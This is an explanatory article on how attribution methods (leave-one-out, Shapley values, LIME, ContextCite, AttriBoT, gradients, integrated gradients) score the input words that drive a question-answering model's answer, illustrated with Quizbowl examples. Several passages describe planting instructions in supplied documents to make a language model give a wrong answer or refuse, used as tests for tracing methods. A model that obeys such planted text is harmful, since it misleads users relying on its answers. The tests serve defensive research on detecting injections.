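# Highlighting the words that drive a question-answering model's answer

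## What it means for a word to drive an answer

Question answering is the task of taking a question in ordinary language and returning an answer. Computers have done it since at least 1961, when a program answered questions about American baseball statistics, and in 2011 IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) treat it as an important function of today's large language models. Most question-answering systems don't show what led to their answers. One common remedy is to colour or mark the input words according to how much each one counted towards the answer. These marked words are called highlights.

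What a highlight means depends on the system underneath, because different systems turn words into answers in different ways.

### Four kinds of system

The simplest example is a search engine. *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes one for trivia that combines all the past questions with the same answer into a single document, labeled with that answer. The engine uses a new question as a search query, finds the document that matches it best, and returns that document's label. The match score is a sum over the words that the question and the document share. Words count for more if they occur often in the document, and also if they are rare elsewhere. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of the rarity weight, "Romeo" occurs in one of Shakespeare's 37 plays and gets a weight of log₁₀(37/1) = 1.57, while "good" occurs in all of them and gets log₁₀(37/37) = 0. Because the score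 is a sum, anyone can see how much each word contributed to it.

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers. The question goes in and a probability for every answer on the list comes out. Rodriguez and colleagues trained several, with about 25,000 possible answers, each one the title of a Wikipedia page. Inside the classifier every word becomes a word vector, a list of numbers (300 of them in several of their models) arranged so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The network combines the word vectors into one vector for the whole question and compares that with a vector for each answer, which gives each answer a score *s*. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

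p(answer *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

Suppose the list held only three operas, with scores of 4, 2 and 1. Their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a word can make an answer more probable just by lowering the scores of the other answers. Word order does not always matter. One of the classifiers averages the word vectors, so the words "inventor, relativity, special, general" lead to Albert Einstein in any order.

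A reading-comprehension model, or reader, takes a question and a passage and picks out the span of the passage that answers the question, so it can only return text that the passage contains. Given a paragraph about Puccini's career and asked which of his operas is set in Nagasaki, it outputs the positions where the title begins and ends.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Tokens are words or parts of words, and in English most are close to whole words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, one token is chosen and added to the text, and the process repeats. This produces answers because answers tend to follow questions in the text the model learned from. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely continuation, and after "Charles" so is "Darwin". The probability of the whole answer is the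 product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "Charles" has a probability of 0.8, and "Darwin" has a probability of 0.95 once "Charles" is in place, then "Charles Darwin" has a probability of 0.76. *ContextCite* (2024), a paper on tracing a model's output back to text supplied with the question, writes the probability of the whole answer as p(R | C, Q), where R is the response, C is the supplied text (the "context") and Q is the query.

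None of these numbers reliably measures whether the answer is right. Search scores are not probabilities. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave trivia players a search system whose top two guesses for one question were the Congo River, with a score of 0.1987, and the Zambezi, with 0.1121. The useful information was the gap between the scores. Neural classifiers tend to overestimate the probability that their top answer is correct, and language models can be completely confident in a wrong answer. A highlight based on answer probability therefore concerns what pushed the model towards its answer, which may still be false.

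### Quizbowl and the clue that gives the game away

Much of the early research on highlights for question answering used Quizbowl, a trivia contest between school or university teams. A moderator reads out a paragraph-long question, and any player may interrupt by pressing a buzzer. Under the usual rules, a correct answer earns 10 points. A wrong answer before the end of the question loses 5 points, and the player's team can't answer that question again. The buzz position is the point in the question where a player or model answers. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the average player on one practice site buzzed after about 65% of the question and was right about 60% of the time.

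The game tests knowledge only because its clues run from hard to easy, an arrangement players call pyramidal. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a question on Puccini's *Madama Butterfly*. The question opens with the heroine's aria "Un Bel Di", in which she describes the day her lover will arrive by boat. It then mentions the consul Sharpless, the opera's only baritone role, and the maid Suzuki. Next, the heroine blindfolds her child and stabs herself when Pinkerton returns with a wife. Only the last sentence names Puccini and describes an American lieutenant's affair with a Japanese woman, Cio-Cio San. A player with a passing knowledge of opera should be able to answer by then.

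The question puts the aria first because few people have memorised the songs of every opera by a given composer. This order is wrong for a computer, because a program with access to enough text can easily identify the aria. Wallace and colleagues point out that a simple system can answer from "Un Bel Di" alone. Some questions can be answered from a single term. "Martensite", a form of steel, appears only in questions whose answer is steel, so a system needs only a rule linking the two. Wallace and colleagues call these trigger words. Feng and Boyd-Graber call them "reflex clues" and give the example of "phosphonium ylide", which should make any well-drilled player answer Wittig.

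People are better at chaining facts together, and they can work out that an opera about an enchanted woodwind instrument must be *The Magic Flute*. Quizbowl is useful for studying highlights because people and computers are good at different things, which still holds for systems newer than those of 2018. In the tournaments run for *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 agents built on language models. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes the top-scoring entry in a 2026 machine contest that added pictures to some of the questions and favored cheap systems. The entry used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to decide when to interrupt, and 72.5% of its buzzes were correct.

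Quizbowl gives a rough indication of what drives an answer, because the words arrive one at a time and an observer can see when the model's guess changes. But the buzz position only shows when the model had enough information to answer. The word that triggers the buzz may do so mostly because of the words before it.

### Telling, using and convincing

When a model correctly answers the whole *Madama Butterfly* paragraph, one might want to know three different things about the paragraph's words, and a highlight can easily fail to distinguish them.

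One question is which words would tell a person the answer. For most people these are "Puccini", "American lieutenant" and perhaps "Cio-Cio San"; an opera lover would add the aria. This depends on what people know, and we can find it out without running the model.

Another question is which words the model used. "Un Bel Di" may have been enough by itself, but "Sharpless", "Pinkerton" and "Cio-Cio San" are also strongly tied to this one opera, and a model that sees the full paragraph could use any of them. Knowing a lot about opera doesn't help determine how much each word contributed, because that depends on the model. When several clues are each sufficient, the model may not need any particular one, and this difficulty recurs throughout the subject.

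The last question is which highlighted words look convincing. Almost any reader would accept a brightly highlighted "Cio-Cio San", even if the model would have given the same answer with the name deleted.

People are even more tempted to assume that a model reasoned as they would when its answer is wrong. In one match reported by Gor and colleagues, an AI player was given only the start of a question, about a large-headed man with a multi-coloured top hat, and answered Willy Wonka with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ. Blaming "top hat" is a guess based on how a person would have made the mistake. It may be right, but the model might have depended more on "multi-coloured", or on the two together.

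Researchers calculate an importance score, a number that estimates how much one word of one input contributed to one answer. "Martensite" may have a large score for the answer steel and a negative one for *Madama Butterfly*, and a word's score can change when the words around it change. For their neural model, Wallace and colleagues define a word's importance as the fall in the answer's probability when the word is removed, which they approximate with calculus to save time. A highlight shows such scores to a reader, usually with stronger colours for higher scores, but the display can also be all or nothing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) formally defines a highlight as a string of ones and zeros, one digit for each word of the input, in which a one means that the word was important to the decision.

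The standard terms for the difference between using and convincing are faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Highlights are faithful if the coloured words are the ones the model relied on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), which is about a much newer way of explaining models, still uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions.

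An explanation can sound sensible without being faithful to the model, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate component trained to imitate human-written explanations. Its output will sound sensible because of that training, but nothing ensures that it reflects what the model did. Conversely, if a model bases its answer on a comma, a faithful highlight will colour the comma and look absurd.

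So nobody can check whether a highlight is faithful by judging whether it looks reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out and will fail on some input. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or even for a particular input.

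### Words in the question and words in the passage

So far the highlighted words have come from the question, but many systems also use a second text that can be highlighted. A reader takes a passage as input along with the question. A search engine has the document it retrieved, and a language model may receive retrieved documents along with the question, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. A search-based system's evidence is the passage or past question it took its answer from.

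Feng and Boyd-Graber showed players highlights in both the question and the evidence. One question asked for an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax in support of the Mexican-American War. The answer was *Civil Disobedience*, and the evidence was a passage about Thoreau, who went to jail for that refusal. The words "refused", "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War" were coloured in both texts. According to Feng and Boyd-Graber, highlights in the question let a player see whether the computer has picked up the right keywords, while those in the evidence help the player judge whether the retrieved text is relevant.

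A classifier has no passage to highlight, and neither does a language model that answers from memory. The link between "Un Bel Di" and *Madama Butterfly* is then stored in the model's weights. Highlighting the aria's name in the question can show that it prompted the answer, but not which training text taught the model the connection. A supplied passage gives more words to highlight but also more room for error, because a language model can ignore the passage and answer from memory even when the passage contains the right answer.

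### Who wants highlights, and for what

Developers want highlights for debugging. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a wrong answer can mean either that the model relied on the wrong part of the input or that it used the right part and drew the wrong conclusion. The two faults need different fixes. A highlight that merely looks sensible is of little use to a developer, while a highlighted comma, however absurd it looks, might be the most useful clue if the model relied on it.

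Question writers want to know which clue let the model answer. Quizbowl writers already try to save "stock" clues, which have come up many times before, for the end of a question, but they can't remember every past question. A writer who sees "Un Bel Di" highlighted can move the aria later, describe it without naming it, or drop it. If the highlight is unfaithful, the writer will rework a phrase that didn't drive the answer, and the model will still be able to answer.

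People checking an answer are in a weaker position because they often do not know the right answer. They can decide how much to trust the answer by whether the coloured words seem relevant. They can also use the highlight to dispute a decision, by pointing to something the model ignored or arguing that the coloured words do not support the conclusion. A plausible but unfaithful highlight does the most harm in these situations. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The judge has less reason to doubt the explanation when it looks more convincing.

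## Scoring words by removing them

The most direct way to measure a word's contribution to an answer is to remove the word and see what changes. This gives an exact result for a search engine, but with a neural model the result depends on which other words are present. Researchers have devised several ways to handle this dependence.

### Search engines, where removal is exact

Feng and Boyd-Graber's trivia system ran on Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine. Since version 5.0, according to Elastic's *Practical BM25*, a series of posts by the company behind it, the engine's default scoring formula has been one named BM25. A document's score is a sum with one term for each word of the query. The blogger ifkarsyah, in *Elasticsearch Internals Series, Part 4*, gives the term for a single word as

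contribution = IDF × tf × (k₁ + 1) / [tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L)]

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. IDF is the rarity weight, log[1 + (N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5)], where N is the number of documents and df is the number that contain the word. The setting k₁, normally 1.2, limits the effect of repetition, and b, normally 0.75, penalises long documents. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count only about twice as much as one.

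Suppose a collection has 25,000 documents, one per answer, and a question contains "Sharpless", "consul" and "opera". All logarithms are natural. The *Madama Butterfly* document is of average length, and the counts are as follows.

| Word | Documents that contain it | Occurrences in this document | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpless | 2 | 3 | 14.47 |
| consul | 250 | 1 | 4.60 |
| opera | 1,000 | 1 | 3.22 |

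Deleting "consul" from the question lowers the document's score from 22.29 to 17.69. This loss of 4.60 is the same whether or not the other two words are still there, so we can find it without running the search again.

Elasticsearch's older formula, described in Elastic's *Practical Scoring Function*, also summed one tf-idf weight per word (frequency in the document times rarity elsewhere), but then multiplied the sum by a "coordination factor" that was higher for documents matching more of the query. Removing a word could therefore change the multiplier as well as the sum. A word can also add a lot to the winning document's score without helping it win. For example, if the document for *Tosca* is equally long and also contains "consul" and "opera" once each, those words add the same amounts to both scores, and only "Sharpless" makes the scores differ.

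Elasticsearch's Explain function reports the contributions themselves by breaking a score into parts under the label "sum of", as Elastic's *Practical BM25* shows for a two-word query. The highlighter is cruder. Elastic's *How highlighters work internally* describes how it handles a search for the phrase "only fox" in a speech from *The Little Prince*. The engine first reduces words to their stems, so that "foxes" counts as "fox", and finds three occurrences of each word. Because the search is for a phrase, it keeps only the one place where the two words are adjacent and in the right order. It then splits the text into sentences, scores those that contain a match, and returns "I'll be the only fox in the world for you" with HTML emphasis tags around "only" and "fox".

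These marks don't show how much each word contributed. "Sharpless" and "opera" would look the same on screen, although one contributed more than four times as much as the other. Elastic's *Highlighting* warns that the highlighter may also mark words that did not match, because it ignores the logic of queries that combine several conditions.

Feng and Boyd-Graber used this highlighter on the text their system had retrieved for its top guess. Their program then coloured every word in the question that was also marked in the evidence. The question highlights therefore came from the evidence, even when a player could not see it. Feng and Boyd-Graber chose a search engine partly because one can determine exactly which words mattered in a model that adds up contributions, whereas any explanation of a neural model is an approximation.

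### Leave-one-out

A neural model combines its words in ways that leave no such sum to read off. Leave-one-out measures a word's contribution by experiment instead. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define the importance score of the word *x*ᵢ in an input *x* as

g(*x*ᵢ | *x*) = f(*y* | *x*) − f(*y* | *x*₋ᵢ)

where *y* is the model's answer to the full input, f(*y* | *x*) is the probability it gives that answer, and *x*₋ᵢ is the input without the word. The answer *y* stays fixed throughout, even if the model would switch to a different answer once the word has gone.

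Suppose a model answers "Which Puccini opera is set in Nagasaki?" with *Madama Butterfly*, at a probability of 0.90. Without "Nagasaki" the probability falls to 0.30. Without "Puccini" it falls to 0.85, and without "opera" it rises to 0.92. Each word's score is the drop in probability when it is removed. The scores are therefore 0.60, 0.05 and −0.02, so a highlight would colour "Nagasaki" strongly and "Puccini" faintly. The negative score means that including "opera" slightly lowered the answer's probability.

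Unlike the contributions in the search engine, these scores depend on the rest of the question. "Puccini" scores only 0.05 because "Nagasaki" still identifies the opera when "Puccini" is removed.

The method needs one run of the model for each word, plus one for the full input. A 100-word Quizbowl paragraph takes 101 runs, and a display that updates as the question unfolds must repeat most of that work at every update. Feng and colleagues called this highly inefficient and replaced it with a gradient approximation that scores all the words in one forward and one backward pass.

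With language models, researchers usually remove sentences from the supplied text and compare the logarithm of the answer's probability before and after. Even an ordinary long answer has a tiny probability, and logarithms make drops comparable. A drop of 0.69 in the natural logarithm means the probability has halved, however small it was at the start.

### Redundant clues and shared credit

Leave-one-out underrates important words when a question contains more clues than the model needs. Suppose the model answers *Madama Butterfly* with a probability of 0.95 when the question includes the aria "Un Bel Di", the heroine's name "Cio-Cio San", or both, and with a probability of 0.02 when it includes neither. If the question includes both, removing either one leaves the probability at 0.95, so each clue scores zero, although together they account for nearly all of the model's confidence.

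The problem also occurs with text that users supply to language models. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) imagine a user asking when the second season of the television series *Andor* comes out. The supplied text contains a sentence giving the date and a planted instruction telling the model to output that date. If either one is removed, the model can still get the date from the other, so neither gets a high score.

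Wang and colleagues hid a malicious instruction in five random places in long documents, which made the model give a wrong answer. They then split the documents into 100-word passages and used each attribution method to pick the five passages most responsible for that answer. On documents from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, only 17% of the passages picked by leave-one-out contained any of the planted text.

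One alternative is to give the model each passage by itself. In the same test, 94% of the passages this method picked were correct, because any one copy of the instruction was enough to produce the wrong answer. But the method fails when clues work only in combination. A model can conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie from "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", but not from either sentence alone. When Wang and colleagues planted pairs of texts that misled the model only together, testing passages one at a time found 14% of them.

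Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, take both situations into account. Imagine starting with no clues and adding them one at a time in some order. Each clue gets credit for the rise in the answer's probability at the moment it arrives. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |R|! (*n* − |R| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(R ∪ {*i*}) − v(R) ]

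The sum runs over every set R of clues that does not include clue *i*. There are *n* clues, |R| is the number of clues in R, and v(R) is the model's probability for the answer given only those clues. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the clues in which exactly those in R come before clue *i*.

Two clues can be added in two orders. If the aria comes first, it raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.95, a gain of 0.93. If it comes second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of the two gains, 0.465, and the heroine's name has the same value. Together they add up to 0.93, the difference in probability between having both clues and having neither. Shapley values always add up to this difference.

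| | Either clue is enough | Both clues are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither clue | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability with one clue | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Probability with both clues | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Leave-one-out score of each clue | 0 | 0.93 |
| Shapley value of each clue | 0.465 | 0.465 |

The bottom row shows a drawback of sharing the credit. The Shapley values are identical in the two cases, even though a question writer who wants to stop the model from answering has to cut both clues in the left-hand case and only one in the right-hand case. Leave-one-out scores differ between the cases, but in the left-hand case they don't show that either clue matters. Someone with the resources to calculate both should do so.

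Computing exact Shapley values is rarely practical, because the model must run once for every subset of clues, and twenty clues form more than a million subsets. Researchers instead draw a few random orders of the clues and average over them, which takes about one run per clue for each order. This was still slow on the long stories in Wang and colleagues' tests, where a single answer took more than 70 minutes on average with 20 random orders.

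### Fitting a line: LIME and ContextCite

LIME (short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, spreads a limited number of runs over all the words at once. It removes random sets of words from the input, records the answer's probability each time, and looks for a simple formula that predicts those probabilities. The formula gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words that are present:

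predicted probability = *b* + *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ

Each *e* is 1 if its word was kept and 0 if it was removed, *b* is a constant, and the weights *w* serve as importance scores. In effect, LIME builds an imitation of the model that works like a search engine. The method is called local because the imitation only has to match the model on variations of this one input. Most versions give more weight to variations close to the original.

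The two redundant clues show how such a fit can go wrong. If all four combinations count equally, the best-fitting formula has a constant of about 0.25 and a weight of 0.465 for each clue. These weights happen to equal the Shapley values here, but the formula predicts the probabilities poorly. It gives 0.25 with neither clue, where the true probability is 0.02, and 0.72 with one clue, where the true probability is 0.95. With both clues it gives 1.18, which is impossible for a probability. The formula fails because it adds the same weight for the second clue as for the first, even though the second clue adds nothing once the first is present.

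*ContextCite* applies the same idea to language models that answer from a supplied text. This kind of context attribution works as follows:

1. Split the text into units, normally sentences.
2. Choose a random subset of the sentences, with every subset equally likely, and delete the rest.
3. Run the model on the shortened text and calculate the probability of the original answer. The model does not write a new answer.
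4. Convert the probability *p* to log[*p* / (1 − *p*)], known as the logit.
5. Repeat with other subsets, then fit a weighted sum like LIME's to the logits. The weights are the scores.

Converting probabilities to logits prevents impossible predictions such as a probability of 1.18, because a logit can be any number (a probability of 0.02 becomes −3.89 and 0.95 becomes 2.94). To score one sentence of a long answer, the method uses the probability of that sentence given the answer so far.

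Fitting the weights would normally take at least as many runs as there are sentences. ContextCite needs fewer because it uses Lasso, a type of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, which the paper found is usually the case. When each sentence was deleted in turn, often only a small number of the deletions at least doubled or halved the probability of a given statement, even in long texts.

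In one of the paper's examples, the model answers a question about the weather in Antarctica using a text of 98 sentences. After 32 runs, the method identified two sentences as mainly responsible for the answer. The measured logits fell into four clusters, depending on whether the text included both sentences, only the first, only the second, or neither. The effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each, so the weighted sum approximated the model well in this example.

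The researchers tested the scores on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The tasks were answering questions from a whole Wikipedia article, answering questions from several short documents, and summarizing news stories. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell after they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of deleting random sets of sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods tested on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Leave-one-out finds the single most influential sentence by definition, so ContextCite could at best match it on that task. But leave-one-out needs a run for every sentence, and the Wikipedia articles averaged 166 sentences, with one containing 872.

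The scores also helped catch planted instructions. In the paper's tests, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. In one apparent failure, the researchers had inserted a string of characters into a Wikipedia article on Tupper Lake, New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but ContextCite attributed the refusal to a different sentence, about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. This attribution was right, since Phi-3-mini refused to summarise the article even without the inserted string.

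ContextCite did less well in Wang and colleagues' tests, which used documents of more than 10,000 words with five copies of the planted instruction. Even with 500 runs per answer, only 72% of the passages it picked on MuSiQue were correct, compared with 94% for the best methods. This is probably partly because a weighted sum doesn't model five interchangeable copies well.

### Getting by with less computing

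All these methods spend nearly all their time running the model, so we can speed them up by making each run faster or by doing fewer runs.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) returns to plain leave-one-out and speeds it up with several shortcuts. The simplest is to store intermediate results and reuse them. A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting the fiftieth sentence doesn't change its calculations for the first 49. Reusing those calculations saves about half the work in theory, and made the method 1.6 times as fast in practice. The scores stay the same, apart from rounding errors.

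The other shortcuts are approximations. One deletes whole paragraphs one at a time, keeps the few whose removal has the largest effect, and then tests individual sentences only within those. For a text of ten paragraphs, this might take ten runs to find the top two paragraphs, then one run for each of their sentences on a much shorter text. The method relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between the two was 0.97 on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that draw on several documents.

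Computing the scores with a smaller model reduces computation the most. To get scores for an answer written by Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues gave the answer to a smaller model of the same family and measured how the answer's probability under that model changed when text was deleted. The probability only has to change in a similar way under both models, so the small model doesn't need to be able to produce the answer itself. Scores from a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's scores, and those from a model with 1 billion had a correlation of 0.88. A more careful variant uses the small model to discard unimportant sentences and the large one to score the rest. When the 8-billion model kept only ten sentences, these included 85% of the ones that stood out in the large model's own scores.

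The shortcuts save different things, so their speedups multiply. Using a model one-seventieth the size cuts the computation in each run by a factor of roughly 70, storing intermediate results can double that factor, and starting with paragraphs reduces the number and length of the runs. Together they made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, so scoring the text took about a thirtieth of the time needed to write the answer. The scores were still closer to exact leave-one-out than those of ContextCite and the other methods Liu and colleagues compared.

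AttriBoT is faster than ordinary leave-one-out but has the same weakness: if two paragraphs give the same fact, it will discard both as unimportant. Also, a highlight calculated with a substitute model shows which sentences influenced the substitute. Given the correlation of 0.88, it is reasonable to assume for most sentences that the large model would give similar results, but a developer trying to explain one strange answer from the large model should rerun the top few sentences on that model.

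Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, reduce the number of runs by choosing the subsets more carefully. ContextCite chooses subsets without using earlier results, so it may use many runs on sentences already shown to be irrelevant. The new method treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must balance trying unfamiliar slot machines against playing those that have paid well. It keeps a running estimate of each sentence's contribution and of how uncertain that estimate is. Before every run, it draws a random plausible value for each sentence and includes the sentences whose values are positive. Sentences with clearly positive estimates are therefore nearly always included, clearly harmful ones are nearly always left out, and uncertain ones are included some of the time. After each run, the method updates its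 estimates using the log-probability of the original answer.

Pan and colleagues report that the bandit method saves up to 30% of model runs. On HotpotQA, with Llama-3.1-8B, they deleted the three sentences that each method ranked highest and measured the fall in the answer's average log-probability per token. The bandit method achieved a fall of 0.676 after 40 runs, slightly more than the 0.666 that SHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values, achieved after 60. The gap was widest after 20 runs, when the bandit method achieved 0.617 and SHAP 0.362. By 100 runs, SHAP was slightly ahead, at 0.704 to 0.693. The bandit method is therefore worth using when each run takes a lot of compute, and Pan and colleagues suggest that the older methods may do better when it doesn't. On news summaries, the bandit method and SHAP were almost level from the start.

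Wang and colleagues' own method, TracLLM, needs fewer runs because it searches in groups. To find the five most responsible passages out of 200, it first divides the 200 into eight groups of 25 and scores the groups with Shapley values or another method. It keeps the best five groups, splits each in half, scores the halves, and repeats until five single passages remain. This takes about six rounds, with at most ten groups in each. On MuSiQue, it picked the right passages 94% of the time and took under seven minutes per answer. Ordinary Shapley values with 20 random orders were right 95% of the time but took 31 minutes.

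TracLLM also scores each passage by averaging only the largest fifth of its contributions across the sampled orders, rather than all of them. A passage like "Bob is taller than Charlie" contributes only in orders where "Alice is taller than Bob" comes before it, and including the other orders would dilute its score. With this change, the scores no longer add up to the total. Two redundant clues would each get close to full credit, which would help an investigator find every planted passage but overstate how much either one mattered.

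The methods above require token probabilities, which many but not all commercial services reveal. When these are unavailable, Wang and colleagues have the model write a new answer for each subset and measure how much its wording overlaps with the original answer. With GPT-4o-mini, this worked about as well as probabilities did with other models.

### Deleting, masking and the size of the unit

One can remove a word by deleting it and closing the gap, or by masking it, which means replacing it with a neutral placeholder. A search engine gives the same result either way if the placeholder matches nothing, but a neural model may not. For example, if a classifier averages the vectors of ten words, deleting one leaves an average over nine, while replacing it with a vector of zeros still divides by ten. This shrinks the average and can lower the model's confidence for reasons unrelated to the missing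 word.

Deletion has drawbacks too. Nobody would ask "Which Puccini opera is set in?", and the probability may fall partly because the input has become strange. A placeholder preserves the positions of the other words but also makes the sentence odd. ContextCite uses deletion, but describes this as a design choice and placeholders as a possible alternative. The documents in HotpotQA have titles, and ContextCite keeps a title as long as at least one sentence of its document remains. Deleting the last remaining sentence therefore deletes the title too, and ContextCite attributes the effect of losing both to that sentence.

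Whole sentences are easier to delete than single words because the remaining text is usually still grammatical. Pan and colleagues chose sentences as a compromise, because single tokens would create far more possible subsets and paragraphs might hide which part of the text mattered.

That compromise suits someone checking an answer against a long document, who mainly needs to know where to look. It is less useful to a Quizbowl writer, who wants to know which phrase to change and whose sentences often contain several clues. The writer needs smaller units, but single words can be too small. If we delete "Bel" from "Un Bel Di", a model may well recognise the aria from the other two words, and the same may be true if we delete either of those instead. All three words could then get low scores even if the name as a whole decided the answer. Treating a name or fixed phrase as one unit avoids this.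 Another option is to start with sentences and divide only the important ones, as MExGen, a 2024 method by Paes and colleagues, does with versions of LIME and SHAP adapted to language models.

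## Scoring words from gradients and attention

Removing words one at a time requires running the model once for every word. Gradients and attention weights avoid these repeated runs. Gradients give an estimate of every word's effect from a single forward and backward pass, and the model computes attention weights as it processes the text. Both can mislead, and most of the newer methods try to correct one or combine the two.

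### The gradient score

The trivia-writing tool that Wallace and colleagues built updated its highlights continually while an author typed. The neural model behind the highlights was a recurrent network, which processes a question word by word, in this case in both directions. The tool used gradients to score the words quickly.

A gradient is a list of slopes. For a word vector of 300 numbers it contains 300 slopes, each giving the rate at which the answer's probability would change if that one number rose slightly. Write *f* for the answer's probability, **v** for one word's vector and **g** for the gradient of *f* with respect to **v**. A first-order Taylor expansion predicts the effect of a small change **d** in the vector by treating *f* as a straight line:

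f(**v** + **d**) ≈ f(**v**) + **g** · **d**

The dot product **g** · **d** multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Masking a word by replacing its vector with zeros amounts to the change **d** = −**v**. Putting this into the formula and rearranging gives

f(**v**) − f(**0**) ≈ **g** · **v**

The left side is how much the probability falls when zeros replace the word, a form of leave-one-out. The right side is the gradient score. Suppose word vectors have only two entries, and take the question "Which Puccini opera is set in Nagasaki?" again.

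| Word | Vector | Gradient | Gradient score | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagasaki | (0.5, 2.0) | (0.20, 0.15) | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Puccini | (1.0, 0.4) | (0.10, −0.15) | 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| opera | (0.6, −0.5) | (0.05, 0.10) | 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02 | −0.02 |

The gradient ranks the words correctly but scores "Nagasaki" a third too low, because Taylor's formula is accurate only for small changes and erasing a whole vector is a large one.

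The method is fast because a single backward pass computes the gradients for every word. The forward pass first computes the layers in order and stores the intermediate results. The backward pass then starts at the answer's probability and calculates how that probability would change with each number in the last layer. It uses those results to do the same for the layer below, and so on down to the word vectors. All the words share the layers above them, so this calculation doesn't have to be repeated for each word.

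Some methods score each word by the length of its gradient and ignore the word's own vector. The length shows how sensitive the answer is to a word, but not whether the word raised or lowered the answer's probability.

### When the output levels off

A slope describes the model only at the present input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how badly this can fail with a function of one variable:

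f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The function rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger *x*. At *x* = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient score is 0 × 2 = 0, even though setting *x*, the only input, to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

This problem is called saturation, and question-answering models are prone to it because probabilities level off near 1. With two possible answers, the slope of the probability with respect to the gap between their scores is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. This shrinks every word's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Flat regions deeper in the network are a bigger problem because they can erase the scores of some words but not others.

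Redundant clues produce such a flat region. Let *a* and *b* stand for the aria and the heroine's name, each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let the output be *a* + *b*, capped at 1. With both clues present the sum is 2, so a slight change in either has no effect on the output and both gradient scores are zero. Leave-one-out also scores both clues zero, because removing either one still leaves the output at 1.

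### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to add up the slopes along the way from an uninformative input, the baseline, to the real one. For entry *i* of the input, the integrated gradient is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here *x* is the real input, *x′* is the baseline and *F* is the model's output. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. The integral is the average slope along that line. A word's score is the sum over the entries of its vector.

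For the function above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output, f(2) − f(0). More generally, for any network that is smooth almost everywhere, the scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

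In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With five points, at *x* = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. By completeness, the scores should add up to the change in output, so if they don't, the program needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5%, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

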